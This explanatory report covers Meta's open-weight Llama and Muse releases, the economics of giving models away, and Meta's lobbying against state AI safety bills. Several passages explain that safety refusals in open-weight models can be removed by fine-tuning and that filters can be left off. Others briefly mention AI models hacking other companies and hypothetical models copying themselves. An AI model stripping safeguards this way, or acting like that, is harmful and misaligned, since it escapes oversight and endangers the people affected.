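# Meta's open-weight AI strategy and its opposition to state AI safety bills

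## Meta, open-weight models and three explanations for its lobbying

Since February 2023, Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has released artificial intelligence models that outsiders can download, run on their own machines and change. The first family was called Llama, and the current one is called Muse. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* (Nolan, 2026), which covers Meta's August 2026 releases, contrasts this approach with that of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which generally keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them. During the same period, Meta campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have held developers of very large models responsible for severe harm. In 2025 it put $65 million into political committees that back candidates friendly to the AI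 industry.

People disagree about why Meta opposes state AI safety bills. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, presents open models as a way to spread power and make AI safer. Critics say Meta gives away what its rivals sell in order to lower the prices they can charge. A third possibility is that Meta dislikes legal duties much as other large companies do, and would have fought these bills even if it had released no open models.

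### Weights, and what it means to release them

A language model is in practice a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and the model's abilities depend on them. According to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, the version of Muse Spark that Meta released in October 2026 has 816 billion weights, with 42 billion active at a time, and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can use the model without asking Meta. When a company keeps its weights private, customers send text to its servers and get text back, and the company can log requests, refuse them, or close accounts.

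An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if its training data, code and licence are not open. Meta usually calls its releases "open source AI". The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the standard definition of that term. In July 2023 it objected that Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricts how people may use it, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing*.

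Meta cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. If OpenAI finds a flaw in a model on its own servers, it can patch the model for every customer. Meta can take a file off its website, but the copies that other people have saved will still work. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a passage from the first International AI Safety Report, which states that nobody can roll back all the existing copies of a model after a public release.

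Users can also remove the safeguards in a released model. Meta trained the Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, scams and bomb-making, but it probably cannot stop someone from downloading a model and training the refusals away, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained in July 2024. This is done by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data, in this case examples of it following instructions. The result is a derivative model, meaning one made by altering another. Fine-tuning works so well here because of how the refusals were added. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and others (2023), who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over the old abilities, which a little more fine-tuning brings back.

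Companies also filter a model's inputs and outputs, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave those filters off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as a basic difficulty of managing open-weight risk. As a partial remedy, O'Brien and colleagues filter dangerous material out of the text on which the model is first trained, so that someone who tampers with the model has less dangerous knowledge to recover.

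None of this settles whether open weights are a good idea. The Singapore document also lists benefits of open weights: they distribute power, reduce single points of failure, and make models easier for outside researchers to study. It acknowledges that releasing some models could enable acute misuse, even with safeguards, and that withholding others could concentrate a great deal of power. It also puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the most capable closed models, so a law aimed at the most capable models will eventually cover models that some developers want to release with open weights.

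### How Meta earns its money

In its unaudited results for 2025, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $200.97 billion. Advertising brought in $196.18 billion of that, or 97.6%, the same share as in 2024. About $2.2 billion came from Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and smart glasses, and $2.6 billion came from non-advertising revenue in the segment that covers Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The results have no separate line for selling AI models.

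OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so a free model of similar quality gives their customers a reason to leave. Meta sells advertisers the attention of people who use its apps, and advertisers keep buying it even when others can download Llama. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, quotes Zuckerberg as saying in 2024 that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" in the way it would for closed providers.

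The business that remark describes may be changing. Meta's capital expenditure was $72.2 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 the company expected to spend $115 billion to $135 billion that year, partly on Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds its most advanced models. Spending on that scale gives Meta some reason to want direct income from its models. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported an operating margin of 31%, down from 43% a year earlier, and quoted Zuckerberg on "entirely new enterprise opportunities" from AI. If Meta comes to depend on selling access to its models, its position will be much more like OpenAI's, and giving away its best model will cost it revenue.

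### Why the fight is in the states

State AI safety bills require developers of the most capable models to prevent or report severe harm. A typical example is Utah's HB 286, which would have made large developers publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, but died in the state senate in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). States took up the subject because Congress had passed no general law on it. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and the industry counted 1,134 state AI bills that year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

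President Trump's administration has since tried to override state laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that none of these is a statute. Without duties like those in the state laws, much depends on companies' goodwill. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and finds that most risk management is still voluntary.

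### Three explanations

The belief explanation is that Zuckerberg's stated reasons are sincere, and that Meta thinks open models are good for the world and opposes bills that would stop people from releasing them. In an essay published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Zuckerberg argued that open models keep power out of the hands of a few companies and let society deploy AI "more evenly and safely". He was still arguing this two years later. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that his essay ranks concentration above every other danger from AI. He has never promised to open everything, though. In 2024 he said that a large enough change in capabilities might make release unsafe, and in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". So a closed model does not by itself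 refute the belief explanation. Whether it does depends on Meta's reason for closing the model and whether that reason fits the model.

According to the complement explanation, Meta opposes safety bills because they threaten the free models that serve its business. A complement is a product that raises demand for another when it becomes cheaper, as petrol does for cars. A company commoditizes a complement by pushing its price down towards its cost, which leaves more of the profit for the company's own product. On this account, AI models are a complement to Meta's apps and advertising, and a free Llama also takes revenue from competitors that depend on selling models. This explanation doesn't require Zuckerberg to have lied about his motives, since his 2024 essay openly makes a business case, citing the billions of dollars Meta saved after it published its data center designs and suppliers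 standardized on them.

Under the burden explanation, Meta opposes a bill because it would bring cost, liability or limits on what the company may do, and Meta would oppose the same bill if all its weights were secret. There is a respectable case for this position. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued in December 2026 that states may define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules weigh most on small firms. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he asked for one national standard. Meta also has plenty of legal exposure unrelated to weights. When it warned investors about American regulation in January 2026, its example was a set of trials over youth-related issues that could end in a material loss.

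The three accounts lead to different expectations about what Meta will do.

| Occasion | Belief explanation | Complement explanation | Burden explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta picks clauses to attack | Clauses that make a developer answer for copies and derivative models outside its control | The same clauses | Any clause that brings cost, liability or limits, including reports and audits that are no harder for an open model |
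| Legislators fix the open-weight problem | Meta relents, and may support the bill | Meta relents; duties on rivals' paid models may even suit it | Meta keeps opposing the bill, or asks for a federal law to override it |
| Meta writes a licence | Few conditions, the same for everyone, with any limits tied to safety | Free for nearly everybody, with limits aimed at large competitors | Terms that disclaim liability; no prediction about who may use the model |
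| Meta has a model worth selling | It releases the weights anyway, unless it can point to a specific danger | It keeps the weights, sells access and gives away weaker models | No clear prediction |

The belief and complement columns agree in the first two rows, and most of the public argument about Meta's motives has been about a bill of the kind those rows describe. SB 1047, as it stood in July 2024, could have required Meta to vouch for derivative versions of its models, and Understanding AI concluded that the only way to comply might be to release no weights. Meta would have objected to that whether it believed in open models or only wanted to keep Anthropic's prices down. Its opposition to a bill that burdens open weights, including its letters about the bill, therefore can't show which explanation is right. Licences and the treatment of valuable models are better evidence.

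Bills are more useful for testing the burden explanation, especially when legislators amend them or when they don't affect open weights. If companies with closed models raise the same objection as Meta in nearly the same words, openness is probably not the reason for it. However, Meta's lawyers may sincerely think that an amended clause still applies to derivative models, in which case continued opposition is weaker evidence of a general dislike of duties than it looks.

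Meta's motives are very likely mixed. Zuckerberg may well believe in open models and also see that they suit his company, but one can hope to find out which motive he would put first when the two conflict. His views matter more than those of most chief executives because he controls a majority of the votes, according to a warning from Meta to investors reproduced by TipRanks, a stock research site. Meta's *Form 10-K* (2025) lists about 344 million Class B shares and 2.19 billion Class A shares in January 2025. Each Class B share carries ten votes, which gives that class roughly 61% of the total and makes his majority possible. But policy staff, lawyers, researchers and political consultants also act in Meta's name, and they may not share his reasons or one another's.

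### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- February 2023: Meta launches Llama.
- 18 July 2023: Meta releases Llama 2, a step that Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, contrasts with OpenAI's retreat from openness.
- May 2024: The California Senate passes SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1.
- July 2024: Meta releases Llama 3.1, together with Zuckerberg's essay in defence of open models.
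- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- April 2025: Meta releases the first Llama 4 models.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate rejects the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- July 2025: Zuckerberg writes that Meta must be careful about what it opens.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower California law on frontier models.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
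- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier models.
- By the end of 2025: Meta has put $65 million into super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.
- April 2026: Meta releases Muse Spark and keeps its weights closed.
- July and August 2026: Two of the committees refund $25 million to Meta, according to New York Times reporting that The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026) relays.
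- 10 August 2026: Meta releases Muse Glimmer, a group of small open-weight models, and says it will open Muse Spark 1.2.
- September 2026: Zuckerberg signs the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 15 October 2026: Meta releases an open-weight version of Muse Spark.
- 3 November 2026: Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, wins a seat in the US House, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports.
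- 3 November 2026: Three newcomers win seats in California's legislature with help from Meta's state super PAC, which spent $2.6 million on five Democratic campaigns by the count in the Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: Representative Lori Trahan outlines a new version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, that would let stricter state laws stand; Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that her Republican co-author has not signed on to the changes.

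## How giving a model away can pay

The complement explanation applies an old idea from software economics to AI. Joel Spolsky, a former product manager at Microsoft, explained it to programmers in Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002). He wanted to explain why large companies that answered to shareholders were paying engineers to write software that anyone could copy. He argued that the free software was a complement of something else those companies sold. He advises companies to push the price of their complements down to the "commodity price". This is the lowest price a complement can sustain, and it arises when many competitors sell indistinguishable goods.

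His clearest case is the personal computer. IBM built its PC from off-the-shelf parts and published a manual of the interfaces so that other firms would make memory cards and drives for it. Cheap add-ins increased demand for PCs. But IBM licensed its operating system from Microsoft, which deliberately kept the right to license it to others. When hundreds of manufacturers used IBM's documentation to clone the machine, Microsoft sold them all the same system. Competition among the cloners lowered the price of a PC, people bought more of them, and Microsoft sold more copies of MS-DOS. IBM later tried to regain control with a patented design called Micro Channel but failed, as the essayist Gwern Branwen recounts in *Laws of Tech*, a collection of similar cases.

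Branwen describes a product such as a smartphone as a stack of layers, each necessary and none of much use alone. No rule settles how the makers of the layers should divide the money, so a company that dominates one layer benefits from encouraging fierce competition in the others. His examples include Facebook's releases of LLaMA and PyTorch, its free software for building models. He observes that companies that sell advertising or hardware release much more than companies that sell the use of models. OpenAI stopped publishing its language models once it was selling access to GPT-3, but it still gave away Whisper, which turns speech into text and so increases demand for paid text models by letting people talk to a computer.

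### A worked example

Suppose a platform has 100 million users and a feature that earns it $10 per user each year. The feature needs a language model, and a rival sells the only good one for $4 per user. The platform keeps $6 per user, or $600 million. Then somebody publishes the weights of an equally good model that costs $1 per user to run. Nobody can charge much more than $1 for hosting it, because a competitor can load the same file and undercut them. The platform now keeps $9 per user, or $900 million, a gain of $300 million a year. If the platform spent $200 million a year to build and publish such a model itself, it would still gain $100 million a year.

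Prices have fallen like this in practice. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (fragments of text) for its open-weight R1 model in January 2025, when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Anyone could host R1, so the cost of renting chips limited its price. DeepSeek's efficient design also accounted for some of the difference.

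But a platform that builds its own model gets the $1 running cost whether or not it publishes the weights, so the $300 million is a return on building the model, not on releasing it. The return on release has to be calculated separately. Suppose outside programmers find ways to run the published model for 80 cents per user, which saves the platform $20 million. Small businesses use the model to write adverts and posts, which brings in another $30 million of advertising. But the platform also spends $10 million on documentation, testing and legal work before release, and loses $15 million of business to a competing platform that uses the free model to copy its feature.

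| $ million a year | Buy from the rival | Build and keep private | Build and release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the feature | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Price or running cost of the model | −400 | −100 | −80 |
| Building the model | 0 | −200 | −200 |
| Extra advertising | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Preparing the release | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Business lost to the copying platform | 0 | 0 | −15 |
| Left over | 600 | 700 | 725 |

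Release is worth $25 million here, a twelfth of what the simple version suggested. In general it pays when

*S* + *D* > *L* + *R*

where *S* is the expected saving after the cost of preparing the release, *D* the gain in demand for the firm's main product, *L* the model sales it gives up and *R* the advantage it hands to rivals. Every term is measured against keeping the model private. In the example *S* is 10, *D* is 30, *L* is zero and *R* is 15.

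*L* is zero only because the platform has no way to sell its model. Suppose it could sell access at $4, with a running cost of $1, to firms that serve 50 million people. That would earn $150 million a year. Publishing the weights would eliminate that income and leave the platform $125 million worse off overall. Release would become unprofitable once the platform's customers had a little more than eight million users between them. (With two sellers the price would probably fall below $4, so the threshold would be somewhat higher.) A company can therefore favour free models for years and then withhold its next one, even if nobody there has changed their mind about openness or safety.

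Chatham House notes that OpenAI began as a non-profit that made openness part of its brand, then turned to selling closed systems. It also notes that the French start-up Mistral launched as an open-source lab in mid-2023 but kept its Mistral Large model closed in early 2024. Stability AI stayed open and fared badly. It paid for the development of the Stable Diffusion image models and published them, but had no other product for them to support. According to Branwen, few people wanted its hosting or fine-tuning services, and specialist competitors, cheap cloud hosts and hobbyists benefited instead.

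### Four ways a release can pay

"Commoditizing the complement" has become a loose name for four different benefits, which depend on release to very different degrees.

Cheaper complements, in Spolsky's sense, raise demand for the main product, as the small businesses' adverts do in the example. Meta therefore gains from cheap AI tools for advertisers no matter who publishes the model, even if it is Alibaba. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an August 2026 count by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Another free model from Meta adds less as the number of good free models grows.

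A firm may also want to avoid depending on a supplier that could raise the price, change the terms or cut it off. Building a private model mostly solves this problem. Releasing the model helps when the supplier's power comes from a standard that everyone else follows. Branwen reproduces an argument from Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999) that Netscape published its browser's code to stop Microsoft from taking control of web page formats. A private browser would have been useless for this, because the plan depended on how many other people used the browser. Meta's data center designs, which Zuckerberg cites as a precedent for Llama, are another example, since suppliers could standardize on them only after Meta had published them.

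A publisher can get free improvements from outside developers only by releasing its product. Raymond's example is the Apache web server. The firms that contributed to it shared the cost and got a better product than any of them could have afforded to build alone in competition with Microsoft. The publisher benefits only if outsiders have the skill and a reason to improve the product, and if it can use their improvements.

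The last benefit, and the one Meta's critics usually have in mind, is denying revenue to rivals. Raymond describes a similar case from the 1980s, when the computer maker DEC funded the free X Window System to stop its competitor Sun from controlling the workstation market through a proprietary graphics standard. Competition then shifted to hardware, where DEC was strong. But a rival's loss is not in itself income for another company. In the worked example, the rival loses $400 million as soon as the platform stops buying from it, before any release, and the platform's own gain comes entirely from its lower costs. Taking away the rival's other customers is worth money to the platform only if the rival would have spent their payments on attacking the platform's main business.

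### What release adds for Meta

Meta could gain from releasing Llama mainly through outside improvements, more demand for its apps and weaker rivals. It did not need to release the model to avoid OpenAI's prices, because it trains its own models.

The evidence is best for the improvements. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compares activity on the code-sharing site GitHub by two groups around the release of the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023. One group was about 6,400 people who had worked on code for language-model papers, and the other was about 4,800 contributors to large projects unrelated to AI. Meta's employees were excluded. Depending on the method and the period, contributions by the language-model researchers rose by 40% to 140% relative to the others. Habibi is cautious about attributing the rise to LLaMA, because much else was happening in the field that spring and GPT-4 came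 out less than three weeks later. When the analysis ends the day before GPT-4's release, it still shows an increase, though a smaller one. In public code, the only kind that Meta could simply take, he found a clear rise among academics and none among researchers in industry. He did not measure how much of this work Meta used or how much it saved, which is the figure needed to estimate *S*.

Giving models away might also weaken Meta's rivals. Taboga has estimates from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of its traffic in one week of January 2025 and 23% in a week of July 2026, but their volume rose nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion to 13.19 trillion tokens a week. Free models took most of the growth in traffic. The closed models might have grown faster without that competition, and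 token counts don't measure revenue, but these estimates show little sign that free models from any source have deprived OpenAI of the business it needs. Taboga's explanation is that customers pay for a service with tools, reliable computing and a supplier they can hold to a contract, none of which comes with the weights alone.

Taboga also tabulates share prices. If free models are good for Meta, its shares might be expected to rise when somebody else releases an excellent one. Between 24 and 27 January 2025, as investors took in DeepSeek R1, Meta gained 1.9% while the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17.0%. Around the release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI in July 2026, Meta lost 5.2%. By then Meta had a closed model of its own, but the fall is weak evidence that it had turned from a buyer of cheap AI into a seller of AI. Kimi K3 was priced close to the best closed models and offered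 no saving comparable to R1's, and the same period included company earnings, a fall in chip stocks and renewed escalation in the war between the United States and Iran. Taboga does not treat either share movement as an effect of the release, and he has only two observations, which would prove very little.

It's also unclear whether rival AI products are complements to Meta's apps. A model that ranks posts or drafts adverts makes Instagram more valuable, but Meta can't sell advertisers the time that people spend talking to a rival's chatbot instead of using Instagram. Branwen says of Google that AI is a complement to its search advertising "right up until it's a substitute", when people get the answer from the model and never see the adverts. Meta has a milder version of the same problem. Publishing a good model may hurt the company with the most popular chatbot, but it also gives every start-up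 the means to build another. Meta would probably rather face many small chatbots than one dominant assistant that could come between it and its users, but the small ones together can take up just as much of people's time. The complement explanation therefore works better for models that run inside feeds and advertising than for models that people talk to.

The 2023 statements of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, fit the theory fairly well. Habibi quotes him telling employees that the company could take generative AI and "build it into every single one of our products". Zuckerberg did not expect much revenue from LLaMA itself in the near term, but hoped for some in the long run.

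The fact that a release fits a business strategy in hindsight is weak evidence that the company planned it that way. Spolsky explains Netscape's free browser as a move to sell more servers, but admits on Joel on Software that its managers more likely went along with whatever their programmers came up with. He also describes how Sun, a hardware maker, undermined its own product by promoting Java, a language that let programs run on anybody's hardware. Companies sometimes release things because their engineers like to, or because they dislike a competitor. Meta could have released Llama for similar reasons, since many AI researchers want to publish their work.

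### What the economic models predict

Economists have started to build formal models of the decision to release weights, and Habibi's is the closest to Meta's situation. In it, a large technology firm owns a share of all the applications that could use a language model. Those applications can use the firm's own model whether or not it is published, so the saving from building it doesn't affect the decision, as in the table above. If the model's quality is *q* and the firm keeps it closed, next year's quality is *q* + ψ*K*, where *K* is the computing that the firm's own applications devote to the model and ψ is how much they improve it. If the firm opens it, next year's quality is *q* + ψ*K* + φ*E*, where *E* is the computing that outsiders devote to it and φ is how useful their work is. Opening the model therefore adds φ*E* to its quality, but the firm loses its income from selling access.

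The firm opens its model only while its lead over the best free alternative is modest. With a larger lead, customers will pay enough for access to outweigh the benefit of outside help. A firm with few applications gains little from a better model and prefers to sell access, while one that owns nearly all the applications has little need for outsiders. Firms between these extremes are the most inclined to open their models. In a sample of 86 prominent models, with data that run to about the start of 2024, Habibi found that a ten-point lead over the best open model on MMLU, a general-knowledge test scored out of 100, was associated with a fall of 10 to 11 percentage points in the chance that a model was released openly. Models from Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 20 percentage points more likely to be open than those of other for-profit companies. Grouping the three hides considerable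 differences, since Google kept its flagship models closed in this period. The theory also leaves out *R*, because it assumes that outsiders who adopt the free model never take customers from the firm that published it.

Habibi asks what a firm would want if it could make the open-source community more or less productive, for instance by lobbying over regulation. While the firm's lead is small or moderate, it wants the community to thrive. Once the lead is large enough for the firm to sell access, it is better off with a weaker community, because the free alternative then improves more slowly. If profit drives Meta's politics, its defence of open models should therefore fade as its own models pull ahead of the free ones, whereas a belief in openness would give it no reason to change.

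*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It measures openness on a scale, ω, from 0 for no release to 1 for a model with every component public and no limits on use. The developer's income is (εω + δ(1 − ω)) times the value of the finished product, where δ is its share of sales and ε is the benefit it gets from a reputation for openness. As ω rises, more of the developer's income comes from reputation and less from sales, and the people who download the model take on the cost of running it. The better the initial model, the more the developer prefers to keep it fully closed, even when reputation is worth a lot. For Meta, ε would have to cover everything the company gains indirectly, including advertising, and a single constant may be too simple for that.

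Releasing a model can also spare the developer some legal duties if the model is open enough to meet a legal definition. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties unless the developer makes money from them. So a company that simply dislikes legal duties may have a reason to publish weights and to argue for a broad definition of "open source". This makes the complement and burden explanations harder to tell apart, at least in Europe.

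Xu and colleagues study a developer that charges for its model and worries about losing customers to a newcomer. Openness makes the model easier to adapt, which attracts customers now, but some of what they learn from it also helps them switch later. The best policy depends on how strongly experience with a model ties customers to it. If the tie is weak, the developer opens up fully and charges a high fee while it can. If the tie is stronger, it restricts openness to keep its customers. If the tie is very strong, it cuts the fee and opens up again, but only partly. Xu and colleagues cite Meta's move from Llama to the closed Muse Spark as a sign that openness is a strategic choice. Their reasoning suits a company that sells access to its models, so it probably applies more to Muse than to Llama.

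Theories of this sort can become too broad to test. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) proposes the term "strategic market openness" for releases that serve a company's goals, whether those goals are capitalist or not. Almost any release would fit that definition. The predictions about leads and model sales are more useful because Meta's behavior could contradict them.

### Does a free model spread power?

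Zuckerberg argues publicly that open models keep power from concentrating in a few hands. Three critics of the industry, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, dispute this in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They argue that claims about "open" AI rely on the appeal of open-source software, where such claims made more sense, and often leave out how concentrated the AI industry is. A programmer can rewrite a free text editor on a laptop, but downloading a model doesn't give someone the means to train the next one. In an earlier version of the paper, *Open (for Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023), they write that AI depends on "specialized and costly resources" that a few large technology companies hold (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). They add that "open" is often more of an aspiration or a marketing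 term than a technical description, and note that powerful companies also try to shape policy by claiming that open AI is dangerous.

Defenders answer that open weights give customers real power. In July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud firms and open-source organizations argued in a letter, summarized by Xu and colleagues, that open weights strengthen competition and keep customers from getting locked in to one supplier. The argument has some merit. Taboga mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and few people in 2023 would have listed it among the companies that controlled AI.

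The two sides are partly talking about different things. Open weights give buyers of AI more choice, as the coalition says, and traffic on OpenRouter suggests that many buyers use that choice. Open weights do much less to spread the ability to train and serve the best models, which is the kind of power that concerns Widder and co-authors. Even Moonshot, which had built one of the strongest models in the world, had to stop taking new subscribers for a time after releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

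## The Llama releases, 2023 to 2025

Meta initially intended Llama only for researchers. When it announced the model on 24 February 2023, a spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that none of the company's products used it. Academics had to apply for the weights, but about a week later somebody posted them publicly online. In April, Zuckerberg told investors that he hoped to make later work more open but that Meta still had to figure out how, The Stack reported. Stratechery, a newsletter on technology and business, concluded from the same call that Meta saw an opportunity in open source but wasn't yet sure how to use it. So the first release was probably not planned to undercut OpenAI's prices. Any such plan came later, with versions that businesses could use.

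| Release | Date | Largest model published, in weights | Main change in terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 65 billion | Research only, on application |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 70 billion | Commercial use, except by the largest companies |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 70 billion | Products must carry a "Built with" notice |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405 billion | Developers may train other models on its output |
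| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | 90 billion | No licence for EU developers to use the versions that take images |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 400 billion | No major change |

Llama 3.1 405B was the first Llama model that Zuckerberg described as matching the best closed models. By November 2024, people had downloaded Llama models over 600 million times, according to Fortune (2024), and Meta had used them to build its assistant, its text tools for advertisers and a feature of its smart glasses. With Llama 4, Meta also announced Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion weights, but *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that Meta gave no release date for it.

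### The safety argument in Zuckerberg's 2024 essay

Zuckerberg defended these releases most fully in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, the essay he published with Llama 3.1. He compared open models to Linux, a free operating system that improved until it displaced most of the competing closed versions of Unix that computer makers sold. He expected open models to displace closed ones in the same way, and argued that this would also be safer, addressing accidents, deliberate misuse and foreign governments separately.

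He uses "accidents" to mean harm that nobody running the model intended. A model might give bad health advice or, in the scenarios that worry AI safety researchers most, copy itself or pursue a goal at humanity's expense. He thinks open models are safer here because many outsiders can examine and test them, and he points out that open-source software has a good security record for the same reason.

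Open weights are only partly comparable to open-source software. A programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code, but nobody can find a model's faults by reading a list of 405 billion numbers. Outsiders with the weights can still do much more than customers of a closed model, because they can run any test they like and study what happens inside the model as it works. How much they can learn depends on what else Meta publishes. For Llama 4, the OSAI Index, which grades models on openness, found a model card but no research paper and no datasheet describing the training data.

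Zuckerberg argues that the test for deliberate misuse should be whether a model helps an attacker more than a search engine would, because models learn from material already on the internet. He accepts that future models may let individuals invent new kinds of harm. When that happens, he wants AI to be in wide use so that governments and large institutions can check small bad actors. He reasons that if everyone has models of a similar generation, whoever has more computing power should have the advantage. He says Meta already protects its social networks this way, using AI systems to catch attackers who have weaker ones.

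Some people wanted American companies to close their models to keep them from China. He thought this would fail because a model fits on a thumb drive, America's adversaries are good at espionage, and few technology companies have the security to stop them. In his view, if every leading model were closed, a few large companies and hostile states would probably have them, while universities and start-ups would not.

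This part of the argument moves rather quickly from the risk that a model could be stolen to the conclusion that Meta may as well publish it. Theft takes time, can fail, and can be made harder by better security, while publication gives everyone the model on the same day. The point became less important six months after the essay, when DeepSeek released R1 and it was clear that Chinese developers could build strong models of their own. At the end of January 2025, Zuckerberg told investors that it was "probably too early" to say what DeepSeek meant for Meta (Fortune, 2025).

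### Can large defenders check small attackers?

People who oppose open release worry most that models will be used for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, two of the dangers Fortune (2025) lists. Their best reply to Zuckerberg is that more computing power protects a defender only if the defender can see the attack and stop it in time. Meta can do both on Facebook because every post passes through its servers and it can delete any of them. No government can monitor private laboratories as closely. If somebody used a model to make a dangerous pathogen, vaccines would take months to produce and distribute, however many chips the authorities owned. Cyberattacks are a more mixed case because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. But attackers can choose targets that may not get those fixes, such as a small hospital running old software.

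The objection is stronger because Meta cannot recall a model after releasing it. If someone discovered a year after release how to make a Llama model give real help with a weapon, Meta would have to rely on everyone else's defences.

Meta says it looks for such dangers before release. Zuckerberg wrote that its staff test each model for the ability to cause serious harm and try to reduce the risk, and that anyone else can repeat the tests. The model card for Llama 4 has a section on critical risks. He had also left open the possibility of withholding a model if its abilities changed enough. This answer was reasonable for the models of 2024, and nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty attack to Llama 3.1. It becomes less reassuring as models improve, because the comparison with a search engine gets harder to pass and a mistake in testing can't be undone once the weights are released.

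Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, made a broader objection in August 2026. After incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies, he asked what made Meta think anyone could control something far smarter than people, Fortune (2026) reported. He was objecting to building such systems at all, so keeping the weights secret would not answer his objection, and outside scrutiny would answer only a small part of it.

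### Meta's own benefit, in the same essay

Zuckerberg gave Meta's commercial reasons at least as much attention as the public ones. He said Apple's fees and app rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want another company to have that kind of control over Meta's AI. The previous section argued that a private model would mostly solve this problem. Zuckerberg argued that a model only Meta used would lose out, as the closed versions of Unix did, because nobody outside Meta would write tools for it or tune chips to run it. Meta would eventually have to switch to whatever everyone else was using. That is a fair point, but it applies to any widely used open model, not only Meta's.

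Zuckerberg expected competition to stay so close that publishing any one model would give away little. He cited the billions Meta had saved through shared data center designs. He also wrote that closed providers make money by selling access to models, but that this "isn't our business model". He said this difference was one reason several of them lobbied governments against open source. Critics make the same kind of claim about Meta's own lobbying.

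Critics who say Meta has a commercial interest in openness are therefore repeating something its chief executive published. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* described the release that day as an effort to shape the industry in Meta's favour, and reported that the company had no plans to sell AI subscriptions. In the essay, Zuckerberg presents the reasons for openness as never conflicting, so readers can't tell from it which would win if they did.

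### What Zuckerberg told investors

Zuckerberg explained the same policy to investors on earnings calls. In April 2023 he said that most companies training language models had business models that led them to a closed approach, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 1Q'23 Earnings Update*. He said Meta could help create an open alternative, and that if much of the industry standardized on it, other firms would improve the tools and find it easier to connect their products to Meta's.

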